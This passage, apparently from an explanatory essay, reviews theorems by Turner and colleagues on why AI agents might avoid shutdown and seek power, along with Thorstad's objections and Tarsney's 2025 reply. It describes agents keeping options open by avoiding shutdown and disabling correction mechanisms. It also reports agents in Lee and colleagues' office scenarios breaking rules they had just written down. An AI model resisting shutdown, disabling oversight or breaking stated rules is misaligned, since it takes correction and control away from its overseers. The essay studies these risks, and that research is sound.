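Here, scoring every image gives the agent a stronger reason to stay in control than scoring only the last one, even though an objective that looks at the whole path might seem safer. Scoring every image distinguishes more futures for a living agent to choose from, but no more for a dead one. The gap widens with time, since each extra move multiplies the number of sequences by four but adds no new last images. Turner concluded that an ideal planner with a random utility function over everything it sees might be far more dangerous than an ideal reinforcement learner with a random reward for each state.

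The result for objectives that include moves depends on the convention that an agent keeps making moves after it is shut down. If no moves were recorded after shutdown, shutdown would again lead to 1 possible future, against 256 for staying on. Turner also points out that adding the agent's last move to each image would turn the second objective in the table into the third. As with coherence arguments, the conclusion depends on what the description of the world includes.

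The counts also concern random objectives, while a designer chooses one. Random scores for moves produce what looks like random twitching, which is harmless in this small world but useless. A deliberately chosen objective can do better. In the discussion of a related essay, Turner relayed a proposal to score any history in which the agent disables its correction mechanism as 0, and to give every other history a positive score based on its last state. The agent would then have no reason to disable the mechanism, although it could still have reason to manipulate people. Turner called the proposal hacky because it directly rules out one bad action.

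### Discounted rewards and less capable agents

In 2021, Turner, Logan Smith and colleagues proved that, under shuffles of this kind and certain conditions on the environment, keeping more options open is at least as likely to be optimal as keeping fewer. Thorstad explains in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that the theorem covers discounted sums with any γ below 1. Discounting therefore can't reverse the tendency, but it can weaken it.

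Suppose an agent can switch itself off or enter a room. Being off gives the same reward forever. The room has an entrance, which the agent passes through once, and two places where it can stay. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four states. At γ = 0.9, entering the room is better in 16 of them. At γ = 0.1, the entrance's reward matters much more than later rewards, and entering is better in only 12, or half.

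These results assume that agents choose the best possible policy, which trained agents seldom do. Turner and Tadepalli instead assume that the decision procedure is retargetable, meaning that changing its parameters can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Their example is Pac-Man, where turning left leads to death by a ghost and turning right leads to a cherry or an apple. Shuffling utilities of 10, 5 and 0 among these outcomes makes death best in two of the six arrangements and a fruit best in the other four. A procedure that doesn't maximise utility can show the same tendency if swapping its parameters can redirect it from the ghost to the fruit.

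In Montezuma's Revenge, an older algorithm called DQN never learns to leave the first room, so no change of reward can send it elsewhere. Suppose a better algorithm can collect a key in the first room and a sword in another, and is rewarded for each item it holds at the end. Swapping the two items' values can make it leave the first room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods are generally easier to retarget, and so will more often produce agents that seek power. They think this tendency is less worrying when a method is retargetable over actions instead of final outcomes, but that such a method is less useful.

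People usually write objectives that reward a few features, and don't score every possible state independently, as Turner acknowledged in a later essay. In Turner's example, an agent plays the strategy game StarCraft II and is rewarded for the resources it holds at the end. If any resource has a positive value, a capable agent gathers it and stays in the game. If every resource has a negative value, the agent throws its resources away and has no incentive to avoid losing. The tendency to seek power therefore depends on which objectives designers are likely to write.

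A chess experiment offers some evidence that options are useful for many goals. According to a commenter on the pixel essay, programs that scored positions with random numbers still played better when they looked further ahead, apparently because they chose moves that gave their pieces more freedom. A position with more possible continuations has more chances to lead to a high random number.

In May 2023, Turner added a note to the pixel essay, calling the essay correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". The note repeats Turner's argument that reward is not a trained system's goal, and adds that trained policies are not optimal. Turner has also said that the theorems may still apply to goals that an agent represents internally and uses to plan.

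The note is right that the counts don't predict what training will produce. But Højmark and colleagues' results with o3 are evidence against separating reward from goals so sharply. Some trained systems also do plan towards goals, wherever those goals come from.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that the theorems don't support the claim that matters for catastrophic risk, which is that a wide range of agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. A proof that power is useful to an agent doesn't establish how much the agent would sacrifice to get it.

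Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a theorem about keeping options open, which in their examples includes avoiding shutdown. They conjectured, but did not prove, that when γ is close to 1, the best policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad adds that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

Thorstad's most inventive objection replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most shuffles favour entering it. If that argument predicts how agents behave, designers can easily make them harmless by adding a Dreamland. If a sensible agent would treat all these states as nearly the same, we can't infer much about shutdown from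 the number of states either.

This objection succeeds against counting states. A defender could count only the differences that an agent cares about, which would treat a thousand ways of counting sheep as one. But the defender would then have to assume what the agent cares about, and Thorstad argues that the theorems were supposed to avoid such assumptions.

Thorstad also questions what we can learn about a real agent from shuffled objectives, since the agent acts on the objective it has. The shuffles matter only if training could easily have given it one of them instead. Thorstad would help an old woman across the street. Most shuffles of Thorstad's values would favour robbing or hurting her, but that doesn't make Thorstad's help a matter of luck. Similarly, training doesn't assign an AI's values at random.

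Thorstad is less convincing about how well current training works. Thorstad claims that language models understand goals sensibly, and reports as evidence that GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. But a model's answer to a question is weak evidence of what it will do during a task. In the office scenarios of Lee and colleagues, agents often wrote down a rule before breaking it. Those violations were far less serious than the catastrophe Thorstad doubts, but they show that understanding a rule isn't enough to ensure that an agent follows it.

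### A narrower claim about power

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) replies to Thorstad's 2024 paper and to related work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. It defends a limited version of the claim without assuming that agents maximise a discounted sum. In its model, an agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events and has a utility for each final outcome. These utilities are random, with no outcome more likely than another to get a high score. The agent has more power in one position than in another if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over the outcomes from there.

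In the simplest case, where one choice leaves open everything that another does and adds something new, Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely to choose the wider range. If the wider range extends the narrower one in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it. The agent will also accept some risk to get the wider range. For example, if its best safe prospect is worth 0.6, full control is worth 1, and a failed attempt is worth 0, it will try to gain control when its chance of success is above 60 percent.

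Most real options open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such options in a way that predicts what random agents will choose. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and has two options. The first lets it eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

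| Agent | Eliminate one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes one outcome (0) and likes the rest (1) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Likes one outcome (1) and dislikes the rest (0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent wants protection from the worst outcome, while the second wants a better chance of the best one. An observer can't tell which choice is more likely without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

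These comparisons also depend on what counts as an outcome. If each outcome records the choices that led to it, two different choices can never lead to the same outcome, so neither can keep all of the other's outcomes available. Tarsney's simplest comparison then never applies. Others can still apply because they treat different outcomes as interchangeable when the agent's utilities are unknown.

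The results are most informative about agents that could gain nearly complete control. Such control would let an agent bring about almost any outcome it liked, so most agents would find it attractive unless the attempt required large sacrifices or their existing prospects were already very good. Tarsney expects the theorems to predict much less in a world where many powerful agents limit one another. Seeking power there usually carries large risks and rules out other possibilities, such as a quiet life.

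Tarsney also considers agents with preferences about their own actions, including an aversion to seeking power. Such an aversion could outweigh any advantage of having power, so no kind of power would attract every agent. But an observer who knows nothing about an agent's preferences has no reason to think it more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it, so the overall tendency to seek power might remain. Designers can try to make the dislike more likely through training, but Tarsney's theorems don't cover how often that would work.
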